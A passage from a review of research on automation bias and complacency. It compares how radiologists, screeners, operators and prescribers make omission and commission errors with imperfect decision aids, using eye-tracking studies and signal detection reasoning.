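Accuracy fell from 88.3% without the aid to 86.3% with it. The reported differences imply that the whole loss came from bags without weapons, where accuracy dropped from about 87% to 83%, while accuracy on bags with weapons stayed at about 90%. So the extra mistakes were mostly false alarms, which is what commission errors would produce.

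Reliable advice clearly made people search less, even though no other task competed for their attention. But the experiment can't show whether people who accepted a false alarm had searched less than those who rejected it, because the averages for harmless bags combine those the aid wrongly flagged with those it correctly cleared. Each participant also saw only two weapons that the aid had missed, too few to test the model's prediction about omission errors.

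### Radiologists with a good AI

AI systems for mammography usually mark locations. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists from 10 institutions as they read 150 examinations, half showing cancer. The radiologists read with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

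| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time to first look at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. With the AI, the radiologists looked longer at the cancers and covered about 14% less of the breast, but they did not look at the cancers any sooner. Total reading time alone would not have shown these changes.

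Two example cases in *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, suggest that marks are not the only reason radiologists search less of the image when they use AI. In a cancer case that the AI scored as very high risk, one radiologist's coverage fell from 8.5% without the AI to 6.3% with it. In a healthy case that the AI scored as low risk, coverage fell from 12.3% to 9.2%, and the radiologist seems to have searched less because of the low score. These two images are weak evidence, since researchers picked them as illustrations.

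The radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy breasts more accurately with the AI. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe noted that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it, so they "could have had more faith" in it.

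Looking less is therefore not evidence of complacency here, because the optimal amount of search under normative sampling might have been even lower. The averages also combine examinations the AI got right with those it got wrong, so they can't show whether the radiologists who searched least missed the cancers that the AI missed. They test the model's claim about attention but not its claim about errors.

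### When the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included enough AI mistakes to examine them separately. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong about 28 of them (47%), missing 14 cancers and marking something suspicious in 14 women without cancer.

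When the AI missed a cancer, the readers usually missed it too. On these cases, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also made fewer fixations per second with the AI (0.44) than without it (0.47), a statistically significant drop.

The model predicts this pattern, but the two changes are very different in size. The fixation rate fell by about 6%, or roughly one fixation over a 30-second reading, while sensitivity fell by almost half. One missing fixation could matter a great deal if it would have landed on the tumour, but a rate for the whole image can't show whether that happened. The readers may equally have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

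In a passage quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), the researchers attribute the misses to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". They add that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. But if readers searched less because the AI had marked nothing, they should also have searched less in healthy women whom the AI had correctly left unmarked, since they could not tell which unmarked cases were mistakes. There were only six such women, so the study could easily have missed a real change in their cases.

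The researchers compared the same readers in two rounds. To show that inspection predicted the error, they would need to test whether readers who missed a given unmarked cancer had looked at it less than those who caught it.

The test also differed greatly from ordinary screening. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, and the readers were new to using AI. In an editorial on the Gommers study, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe put the rate of cancer in North American screening at about 0.4% and noted that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. At that rate, an AI that caught 90% of cancers, to pick a figure for illustration, would leave four unmarked among 10,000 women. A radiologist could go years without learning that the AI had missed a cancer, and according to the model, this is how carelessness grows.

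Older marking software may already have had this problem in practice. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) used eye tracking to examine the software's drawbacks when cancers are rare. They note that several large studies had found no benefit for cancer detection, although clinics used the software on millions of women a year.

### When the AI marks something harmless

In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the AI wrongly marked 14 healthy women. Readers correctly cleared only 21% of them without the AI, probably because whatever misled the AI also looked suspicious to people. With the AI, they cleared 39%, so the wrong marks went along with fewer false alarms, contrary to a simple account of automation bias.

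Their fixations on these cases also shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. (An AuntMinnie article reports this change for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the false marks.) The researchers took this as a sign of a "quicker, more superficial review". If so, more superficial looking went with better decisions, the opposite of what the model predicts for commission errors.

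The scores on the marks may explain this. The system marked every region that scored 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three AI marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Without the AI, six of the ten readers marked something on it as suspicious, and with the AI only two did. A reader might reasonably take a score of 35 to mean that a region is probably harmless. The researchers counted such a mark as a false positive, but readers who felt reassured by it were following correct advice.

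Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing in the second round to call women back for more tests. They would then have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, whether or not the AI had changed where they looked.

### Three radiologists

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. CAD is computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious places, in this case with boxes. The boxes imitated an AI that was wrong about 36 images (20%). The correct boxes came from the image collection's annotations, and a radiologist placed the false ones by hand. The study is small, but it gives results for each reader, so gaze can be compared with errors.

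As expected, the radiologists looked at a nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer when a box correctly marked it. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs than they did without boxes, so drawing attention to one place does not have to reduce attention elsewhere.

The researchers analysed gaze only for correctly marked nodules, so their study does not test the model. The error counts below come from the percentages they reported.

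| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung area covered without boxes (median) | 68.0% | 46.8% | 62.4% |
| Lung area covered with boxes (median) | 85.5% | 52.9% | 73.9% |
| Unmarked nodules found without boxes | 14 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Unmarked nodules found with boxes | 17 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Healthy images with a false box misread, boxes hidden | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
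| Healthy images with a false box misread, boxes shown | 1 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Radiologist 2 covered the least lung and made by far the most errors of both kinds when the boxes were visible. That fits the model's prediction that people who miss the most unreported problems will also follow wrong advice most often.

But Radiologist 2 covered even less lung without the boxes, and in that condition found more of these nodules than either colleague. Limited coverage alone therefore can't explain the drop from 16 nodules to 2. This radiologist may have searched the unmarked images far less when boxes were in use, which the gaze analysis did not cover, or may have seen the nodules but treated a missing box as proof that a spot was harmless. With three readers, these results can only suggest what to study next.

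The order of the sessions could also explain these differences. Matsumoto and colleagues always showed the boxes in the first session, and the radiologists looked more with them. Taib and colleagues always provided the AI in the second, and the readers looked less with it. If people look less at images they have read before, both results would appear without any effect from the computer. However, Taib and colleagues found no change in gaze when the AI was right, although familiarity should have affected those cases too. Giving half of the readers the aid first would separate its effect from that of familiarity.

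### Finding a tumour and calling it harmless

A wrong mark can also affect how a person judges something they have already found. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a paper on how people search with imperfect marks, divides the task into two stages, finding a possible mass and judging whether it is cancer. Its explanation of missed cancers starts with the first stage, where a mark probably makes people prioritise one area and search the others less.

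In the paper's first experiment, though, participants were also more likely to call a cancer benign when the image had an incorrect mark. They had found the mass, so withdrawn attention can't easily explain the mistake. The same laboratory saw this effect in only some of its other experiments, so it is uncertain how large the effect is and when it occurs.

This is a problem for any study that counts missed cancers as omission errors and attributes them to less searching. A radiologist might send a woman home without ever looking at her tumour, or after looking at it, finding it slightly worrying and dropping the worry because the AI had not marked it. Eye tracking can separate many of these cases if researchers report whether each radiologist fixated the missed tumour and for how long. Even a long fixation would not show whether the radiologist had taken in what they saw, for the same reasons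 that fixations are a limited measure in cockpits.

### Getting people to look back at the evidence

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, came close to the stronger test of changing how people look and then counting their errors. They asked 56 people with clinical training, from medical students to attending physicians, whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each person judged 24 images, each with a recommendation that the researchers presented as AI advice. The recommendation was wrong for six images (25%), and the researchers did not tell participants how often to expect mistakes.

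Half the participants could open a card that named the region to check and the visual signs to look for. The card gave no confidence score or heatmap, so it could help only those who looked at the X-ray. When the recommendation was wrong, participants with the card moved their eyes between the recommendation and the X-ray more often than participants without it, and looked at the X-ray for longer. An exploratory analysis suggested that participants with the card were also less likely to adopt a wrong recommendation without checking it.

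The researchers decided who got the card, so it plausibly caused the extra looking, but they describe the link only as an association. Participants may also have looked longer because they had already realized that something was wrong. For example, someone told by the card to look for a blunted angle at the base of the lung will look again after finding a sharp one, much as the AutoCAMS students slowed down when a reading contradicted the aid. The study had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the advice had drawn attention away from the X-ray.

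Researchers also need to check which part of the display received the extra attention. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) describes a simulation in which physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while receiving AI treatment recommendations, some of them unsafe. The physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, yet they did not stop all the unsafe ones. Looking longer at a recommendation does not verify it, because the raw data come from the patient and the monitors.

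The evidence outside medicine is thinner. *GazeCopilot* (2025), a paper on AI assistants for programmers, summarizes two gaze studies. In one, students with little confidence in their ability were more easily misled by wrong AI output and caught fewer of their own mistakes. In the other, programmers who did not know that a language model was involved were more likely to overlook flaws in the code's logic. *GazeCopilot* treats the second result as an example of automation bias, which is doubtful because people can't be neglecting the code out of trust in a model they don't know about. The result suggests that knowing about the model made the other programmers more careful.

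## Are missing advice and wrong advice the same kind of failure?

Missing advice and wrong advice seem to be different kinds of failure. Omission and commission errors often change separately, and in some experiments one increased while the other stayed the same or decreased. This counts against general carelessness as the cause of both. A single attentional process could still underlie them, because a person can watch one function of an aid closely and neglect another.

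### When an aid disappears or misleads

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two failures directly. Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process-control system, either with an aid or, in a control group, alone. The aid was right for several trials, long enough for people to come to depend on it. Then, without warning, it gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice.

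Both groups were therefore facing a first failure, which matters because earlier comparisons of missing and incorrect advice had confounded the type of error with how much people expected it.

While the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Its failure undid all three benefits to some extent. People took longer and became modestly less accurate when the advice disappeared, but accuracy fell much further when the advice was wrong. Wickens and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to complacency and the larger one to automation bias.

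Those labels are a choice of terms and can't show that the causes differ. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey count both omission and commission errors as results of automation bias, while Merritt and colleagues list both among the possible results of complacency.

One lapse could also produce both results. People who have stopped looking at the raw data may act on a wrong diagnosis because it gives them an answer. If the aid gives no diagnosis, the same people know they have to work it out themselves, so they check the gauges, take longer and mostly get it right. The slower diagnoses after missing advice fit this account.

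A missing diagnosis is also easier to notice than a missing alarm. Someone who expects a diagnosis and gets none knows the aid has failed, but an alarm that stays silent looks the same whether the system is healthy or broken. We may therefore learn little from the experiment about the omission errors that worry people most, in which nobody knows there is anything to diagnose.

### Mammograms without marks

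Mammography is a harder test case, because film readers often can't tell an unmarked cancer from an unmarked healthy breast. Film readers are the radiologists, radiographers and other clinicians who examine mammograms and decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a British trial in which marking software had made no significant difference to the average accuracy of 50 film readers.

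Twenty readers from the trial used the software on 60 new cases, half of them cancers. The software marked the right place in only 10 of the 30 cancers. It marked only wrong places in 11 others and left the remaining 9 unmarked. The researchers did not tell the readers that the software would do much worse than before.

The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers had 19 other readers judge them without the software. This group recalled 68%.

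| Type of case | Women recalled, readers without software | Women recalled, readers with software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, marked (12) | 13% | 8% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 12% | 6% |

The largest difference was for unmarked cancers, which readers detected less than half as often with the software as without it. Six experienced readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were, and the researchers used their judgements to class six cancers as probably undetectable on a mammogram. The gap was still large without those six, with readers detecting 54% of the unmarked cancers alone and 33% with the software.

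The researchers acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. They planned the second study only after seeing the first, so they could not assign readers to the two conditions at random. This may matter, because readers with the software recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including the cancers that it had marked correctly, although that difference could be chance. Those readers may have been stricter to begin with, or the software may have made them stricter.

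Signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they require before saying "yes", gives a rough idea of how much strictness could explain. Its measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of cancers recalled) − z(share of healthy women recalled)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For unmarked cases without the software, d′ is −0.10 − (−1.18), or about 1.07. If readers with the software had been equally good at telling cancers from healthy breasts, and had only become strict enough to recall 6% of healthy women instead of 12%, they would have recalled about 32% of the unmarked cancers. They actually recalled 21%.

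So strictness could account for a little over half of the fall from 46%, and the rest needs another explanation, such as less searching. The calculation pools readers of different skill and assumes that their suspicions follow bell curves of equal width, so it's only a rough guide.

### A missing mark can be evidence

Alberdi and colleagues thought some readers had probably searched less when they saw no marks. But they also suspected that readers sometimes found the abnormality and then decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

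That can be a reasonable inference. The software produced so many false marks that an unmarked image was unusual. In the sets of 60 cases that readers had seen in the original trial, one or two of the unmarked cases were cancers and between six and 11 were healthy. The chance that an unmarked case was a cancer was therefore between 8% and 25%, compared with about a third for all cases in the trial, so an absent mark was good evidence that a woman was healthy.

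A missing mark was weaker evidence against cancer in the new cases, but it still halved the odds, from 1:1 to 1:2. Half of all the cases were cancers, compared with a third of those without marks. The researchers had deliberately disguised the change, so readers relying on their earlier experience would have given a missing mark too much weight.

Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Five of them thought the software's marks had been more useful than in the original trial because fewer were distracting. The software had also given them fewer correct marks on cancers.

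*Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several routes to an omission error, some of which involve no complacency. A reader may spend so much time explaining away false marks that little is left for searching. A reader may also be less cautious when first looking at the films, knowing that the marks are still to come. They provisionally decide against a recall for a slightly suspicious shadow, and keep to that decision if the software then doesn't mark it.

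This second reader looked at the right place, noticed the shadow and broke no rule. The instructions told readers not to drop a planned recall just because the software had marked nothing, but this reader never planned one. The effect would be hard to prevent by telling people to be careful, and eye tracking would show a good search.

The remedies also differ. Requiring readers to record a decision before they see the marks might stop them from cutting a search short, but it would not help a reader whose first decision is already less cautious. The extra paperwork could also leave everyone with less time to search.

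Mark Hartswood and his colleagues observed some of this behaviour directly in readers at work, as Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues report in *Computer Aided Detection*, a chapter in a handbook on medical images. Some readers treated the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a woman. One said of a doubtful case that they would probably let it go without the mark, but would probably recall the woman now that they had seen it. The designers had intended the marks only to draw attention to places worth examining.

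These readers' errors are hard to fit into the shared-attention model, because they come from how people weigh the software's output after looking. Nobody has measured what share of the missed cancers arose this way.

*Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* examines a case between missing and wrong advice. Thirty-five students chose which of five images matched a reference image, saw an aid's answer and then gave a final answer. Their final performance was worst when the aid agreed with a wrong first choice. This is partly expected, since they had started out wrong and nothing prompted them to reconsider.

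Wrong advice can have much the same effect as a missing alert. A pharmacist who puts the wrong pills in a bottle may be equally reassured by a scanner that displays "correct" and by one that beeps only at mistakes and stays silent. Trusting the first scanner would be an error of commission and trusting the second an error of omission, though the difference lies mostly in the scanner's design.

### Did wrong marks cause false recalls?

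Alberdi and colleagues found no sign that the software's wrong marks led readers to recall more healthy women, as they should have if the software had made them generally more careless. Readers with the software cleared 92% of the healthy women it had marked, compared with 87% for readers without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Taib and colleagues later found a similar combination of more missed cancers and fewer false alarms.

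Scoring whole cases can hide commission errors, however. The handbook chapter describes a later analysis of 5,839 reports from the original trial, covering 59 women with cancer, that recorded which spots each reader found suspicious. False marks made readers more likely to judge a harmless spot to be cancer. Because these women had cancer, recalling one for the wrong spot still counted as a correct decision.

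About 13.5% of the recalls in that analysis were for harmless spots. The share was similar with and without the software, so the extra suspicion that false marks created does not seem to have decided many cases. But that suspicion does mean that the readers were not immune to wrong advice, although the figures for healthy women might suggest they were.

Software may also have a different effect in ordinary clinics. Alberdi and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Joshua Fenton and his colleagues of more than 200,000 patients at 43 screening centres over four years. When radiologists used marking software, recalls and biopsies increased significantly, without a matching improvement in the share of cancers they found. Some of the extra recalls were probably commission errors, but we can't tell from a higher recall rate whether a wrong mark prompted any particular recall.

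The chapter also covers an experiment by Stephen Taplin and his colleagues in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without the software. With the software, they were less likely to recall women whose visible cancers it had not marked, but they also made fewer false recalls. Across these studies, missed cancers and false recalls do not consistently rise and fall together.

### Silence and alarms

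Wickens and colleagues explained their drone experiment by distinguishing between relying on an alert system's silence and complying with its alarms. Alberdi and colleagues point out that too much reliance leads to omission errors and too much compliance leads to commission errors.

Meyer, who introduced the distinction, also worked out how a sensible person would respond to an alarm. When it sounds, only its positive predictive value matters, which is how often its alarms are genuine. While it's silent, its negative predictive value matters, which is how often silence means that nothing is wrong. A person should therefore be able to lose faith in the alarms without losing faith in the silence. For example, a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast may still never miss a fire, so its owner can ignore it while making toast and still trust its silence at night.

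Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. A gauge failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alert, one had a perfect alert, one had an alert that also gave 32 false alarms, and one had an alert that missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students whether their alert was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

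| Alert | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Average response time to a genuine alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s |
| False alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s |
| Missed failures | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s |

The predictive values follow from the number of errors the researchers programmed. Students whose alert missed failures behaved as Meyer's analysis recommends. They responded to genuine alerts as fast as students with a perfect alert, but they tracked the target less well while the alert was silent, presumably because they were checking the gauge.

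Students whose alert gave false alarms responded slowly to genuine alerts, which was also sensible. The gauge was always fine when their alert was silent, so they had no need to watch it until the alert sounded. But before any alert, they tracked much worse than students with a perfect alert, and worse even than students who had no alert and had to watch the gauge all the time.

Dixon and colleagues offered several possible reasons. False alarms are noticeable and annoying, so they may lower trust in the whole system, and the interruptions may disrupt the other task. Students may also have checked the gauge in advance to judge the next alert more quickly, although they took longer.

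False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while missed failures reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues pointed out that their result does not rule out a single process. One feeling of trust could control both responses, with false alarms damaging it badly and misses damaging it slightly. If people stopped relying on silence after a slight loss of trust, but stopped responding quickly to alerts only after a severe one, the results would look the same.

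### Do the two influence each other?

That experiment may be flawed because every alert was perfect in at least one respect. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, therefore used alerts that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each grid, they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat".

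The researchers measured how much each cue changed a student's willingness to say that the digit was there, compared with blocks that had no cues. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. Students in the group whose red cues were right 95% of the time relied on the green cues, but students in the group whose red cues were right only 75% of the time gave the green cues no weight. Changing the accuracy of green cues had no significant effect on how students responded to red ones.

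Dixon and colleagues found the same lopsided pattern. False alarms being easier to notice can't fully explain it, because students saw a cue in every trial and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggested instead that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them stop relying on an all-clear. They concluded that reliance and compliance are separate but not independent. With about 15 students per group, though, the lack of an effect on compliance is less certain than the effect on reliance.

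The students in this experiment relied too little on the cues. They would have found more of the digits, with fewer false alarms, by copying the cues and ignoring the images. People can give an aid too little weight as well as too much, even within a few minutes of starting to use it.

The asymmetry may depend on the stakes. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), when the researchers made the situation seem risky, people whose alarm was prone to false alarms checked again more often after both alarms and silence, while those whose alarm was prone to misses did so only after silence.

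### One mechanism or two?

These findings help to interpret the training experiment by Bahner and colleagues, in which meeting missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors.

The two errors may have different mechanisms. If so, training people to monitor a system that gives no alert may not help them judge a diagnosis it offers.

The result could also mean that people apply one attentional process separately to each function. A missed alarm is evidence that the alarm can't be trusted when it is silent, but not evidence about the accuracy of diagnoses. By Meyer's reasoning, even a perfectly careful person would respond to a miss by checking the gauges more when the alarm is silent, but would treat diagnoses as before. The whole result is therefore consistent with the shared-attention model.

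Conversely, in the same group's 2006 experiment, training with wrong diagnoses improved only the checking of diagnoses. Since each kind of training affected a different behaviour, it is unlikely that a single general level of trust or carelessness controls both. However, both studies were small, so either could have missed a real effect on the other behaviour.

An experiment could separate the two readings by using an aid with two alarms, one for oxygen and one for nitrogen, and a diagnosis for each. During training, only the oxygen alarm would miss faults. If people became more careful when either alarm was silent, but no more careful about oxygen diagnoses, they would be treating silence and advice differently, as two mechanisms would suggest. If they became more careful only about the oxygen alarm, they would seem to be learning about each function separately, which one attentional process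 could explain.

### Agreeing takes less evidence than disagreeing

People also do not check all advice equally, even when they are equally unsure about it. Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, gave participants a low-stakes monitoring task and a system they called an "assistant". Its cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% of the time for the other, so the second group's best guess was the opposite of what the cue indicated.

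Someone in either group who made the best guess without checking would be wrong one time in ten, so checking was equally useful to both. Yet the group that had to contradict the cue put a great deal of effort into checking, and the group that could agree with it did not. Günzler and Manzey called this tendency a "commission bias". Participants had behaved almost identically in an earlier study with higher stakes and a system described as an alarm.

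If attention depended only on how likely the aid was to be wrong, the two groups should have checked about equally. The difference suggests that agreeing with an aid feels safer than overriding it, and that people accept a risk of error when agreeing that they won't accept when overriding. Some of the difference may have a simpler cause. A cue that is wrong nine times out of ten is odd, so participants may have checked to confirm that they had understood it.

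This preference may help explain why wrong advice did more damage than missing advice in the 2015 experiment. People who receive a wrong diagnosis can agree with it and need evidence to reject it, whereas people who receive none have to find evidence for any answer at all. Wickens and colleagues recommended that aids show when their advice is less certain, which would give people a reason to check it. This would help much less with omission errors, because an alarm that misses a fault normally gives no message that could be marked as uncertain.

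## Do the errors need competing tasks, or can the weighing of evidence explain them?

People miss automation failures mostly when they have other work to do, but they also follow wrong advice when they have only one task. In some experiments, people reached the right answer by themselves, then gave it up when a computer disagreed. The weight they gave the advice explains those errors better than reduced attention does, but it poorly explains the errors people make when the evidence against the aid is plain.

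In the shared-attention model, workload helps determine whether a tendency towards complacency turns into neglect of the raw data. If that is right, removing the other tasks should bring people's attention back to that data.

### Monitoring with and without other work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed either low or high for some participants and alternated between the two every 10 minutes for others.

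After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review reports detection rates of 33% with constant reliability and 82% with variable reliability. When people only had to monitor, they detected malfunctions very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

The single-task result is good evidence for an attentional explanation. The routine's silence meant the same thing whether or not people were also steering. If people had missed malfunctions only because they gave the silence too much weight, they should also have missed some when monitoring was their only job.

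The alternating routine's average reliability lay between the two constant levels. If people had decided how much to check from average reliability alone, they should have done about as well with it as with the constant routines taken together, but they did far better. The changes in reliability probably gave them a reason to keep checking, which is sensible for someone who can't tell whether reliability is currently high or low.

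Participants in that experiment met many failures, unlike most people who use real automation. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman included only one failure. People doing all three flight tasks at once were worse at detecting this automation failure than at detecting engine malfunctions under manual control. Complacency therefore does not depend on a long series of failures.

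Learning might also produce complacency without any competition for attention. The network simulation in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces both the basic effect and what happens when the automation occasionally hands the task back to the operator. A network could do this if the link between a gauge reading and a response weakened whenever the automation acted first, then recovered with manual practice. An operator who learned this way might see the gauge well but be less ready to act on it. This theory would still have to explain why people with no other task stayed good at monitoring, since the automation acted first for them too.

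### Prescribing with wrong alerts

Human factors researchers have generally held that automation bias occurs only when people handle several tasks at once. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested that view in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), in which 120 medical students each prescribed for nine fictional patients. The 2019 paper later analysed the same students' use of a drug reference.

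The researchers varied the workload as well as the quality of the alerts. Simple cases had three drugs and six pieces of information that could matter, such as an allergy or a test result. Complex cases had eight drugs and 17 pieces of information. A third set of cases was otherwise simple, but the system interrupted students while they read the drug reference. They had to find and remember three pieces of information and calculate a dose before continuing.

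| Type of case | Missed the dangerous drug, no alerts | Missed the dangerous drug, wrong alerts | Left out the safe drug, no alerts | Left out the safe drug, wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 46% | 79% | 3% | 69% |
| Simple, interrupted | 55% | 79% | 6% | 60% |
| Complex | 48% | 75% | 13% | 64% |

Wrong alerts greatly increased both omission and commission errors in every type of case. When alerts were wrong, neither interruptions nor longer lists significantly affected either type of error. Students made many errors of both types in the simplest cases, with no deadline and no second task.

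Load may still matter. Without alerts, students missed almost as many dangerous drugs in simple cases as in complex ones, so the complex cases may not have been much harder. The interruptions were also mild. A partly completed order stayed on the screen and was easy to resume, whereas the 1993 participants had to steer continuously. The interruption appeared only when a student opened the reference, so the comparison left out students who never opened it.

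The results are still a problem for the idea that other work must draw attention away. Checking a drug takes effort even when people have time to spare, and an alert system gives them a reason to avoid that effort. The 2019 analysis found that students who did not open the relevant reference made more errors. Reduced attention can therefore explain many of the errors, if people sometimes withdraw attention even when they don't need it for another task.

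Lyell and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of verifying the automation may matter more than the number of tasks, and that having several tasks adds to that difficulty. They contrast their result with a 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system less well as the task became more complex. The easier displays had gauges with the critical zones marked, while the harder one showed raw numbers and participants had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading.

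Students also prescribed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of cases with correct alerts, often explaining that the patient needed it for a particular condition. These students had seen the warning and given more weight to something else, so people do weigh automated advice against other information in this task.

### Giving up a right answer

The clearest case of advice outweighing a person's own judgement is an experiment with general practitioners by Goddard and colleagues, which Lyell and colleagues describe. The doctors chose prescriptions for a set of clinical scenarios and then received computer advice. A significant number changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after wrong advice. The doctors' accuracy without advice was lower in harder scenarios, but difficulty did not affect their commission errors.

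These doctors had taken in enough of the scenario to answer correctly before they saw the advice, so a failure to look at the evidence can't explain why they changed their minds. They may not have gone back to the scenario before switching, but their first answers were based on it.

Changing the answer could still be reasonable, for the same reason that an operator should sometimes trust a reliable aid over the gauges. Suppose one of two drugs is right, a doctor is 60% sure of the first, and a computer that is right 80% of the time recommends the second. If their mistakes are independent, the computer has about a 73% chance of being right. The doctor should switch, even though this will sometimes mean giving up a right answer.

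### Full attention and wrong advice

Signal detection theory can show how many of the errors the weighing of evidence alone might explain. Suppose an operator has to decide from a jittery pressure gauge whether a pump has failed. On some scale, the readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging −1 for a healthy pump and +1 for a failed one. If healthy and failed pumps are equally common, the operator does best by reporting a failure whenever the reading is above 0, and is right 84% of the time.

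Now an aid that is right 90% of the time reports a failure. Before the operator has looked at the gauge, the odds of a failure have gone from 1:1 to 9:1, so weaker evidence is enough to confirm it. The best cut-off moves to

cut-off = −ln(9) / 2 ≈ −1.10

where 2 is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. When the aid reports a healthy pump, the cut-off moves to +1.10 instead.

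When the aid reports a failure in a healthy pump, the reading will still be above −1.10 about 54% of the time. An operator who reads the gauge carefully every time and gives the aid exactly the weight it deserves will therefore follow 54% of its false reports of failure. Without the aid, the operator would have reported a failure in only 16% of those cases. The figures are the same for failures that the aid misses. Overall, the operator with the aid is right 93% of the time, more often than the operator or the aid alone.

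In this example, omission and commission errors rise together although the operator's attention has not changed. The shared-attention model also predicts that they rise together, so this pattern alone would not show that attention was the cause.

A second operator copies the aid without reading the gauge 45% of the time, and otherwise reads the gauge and ignores the aid. The table compares the two operators, first with the jittery gauge and then with a clearer one whose average readings are twice as far apart.

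| | Weighs the gauge and the aid | Copies the aid 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Follows wrong advice, jittery gauge | 54% | 54% |
| Is right when the aid is right, jittery gauge | 98% | 91% |
| Follows wrong advice, clear gauge | 7% | 46% |

When the gauge is jittery, the two operators follow wrong advice equally often, so counting commission errors doesn't distinguish them. With a clear gauge, the operator who weighs the evidence makes fewer of these errors, because a strong reading outweighs the aid's advice, while the operator who isn't reading the gauge makes nearly as many as before.

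The results of the 56-student AutoCAMS experiment better fit an operator who copies the aid, because the readings plainly contradicted the wrong diagnosis and nearly all the students without an aid got the fault right. The same is true of Skitka's flight simulator, where students knew that the gauges were always accurate, so anyone who read them properly should have given the aid no weight when the two disagreed. With mammograms, though, a faint shadow is weak evidence either way, and the error rate fits both less searching and a stricter standard for recall.

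Overall accuracy is also hard to interpret, because people can do worse than their aid either by looking too little or by trusting the aid too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people working with an aid did worse than the aid would have done alone. In the example, the ideal operator would never do worse than the aid, but the copying operator would, with 87% accuracy against the aid's 90%. An operator who read the gauge every time but treated the aid as only 60% reliable would also do worse, with an accuracy of about 88%.

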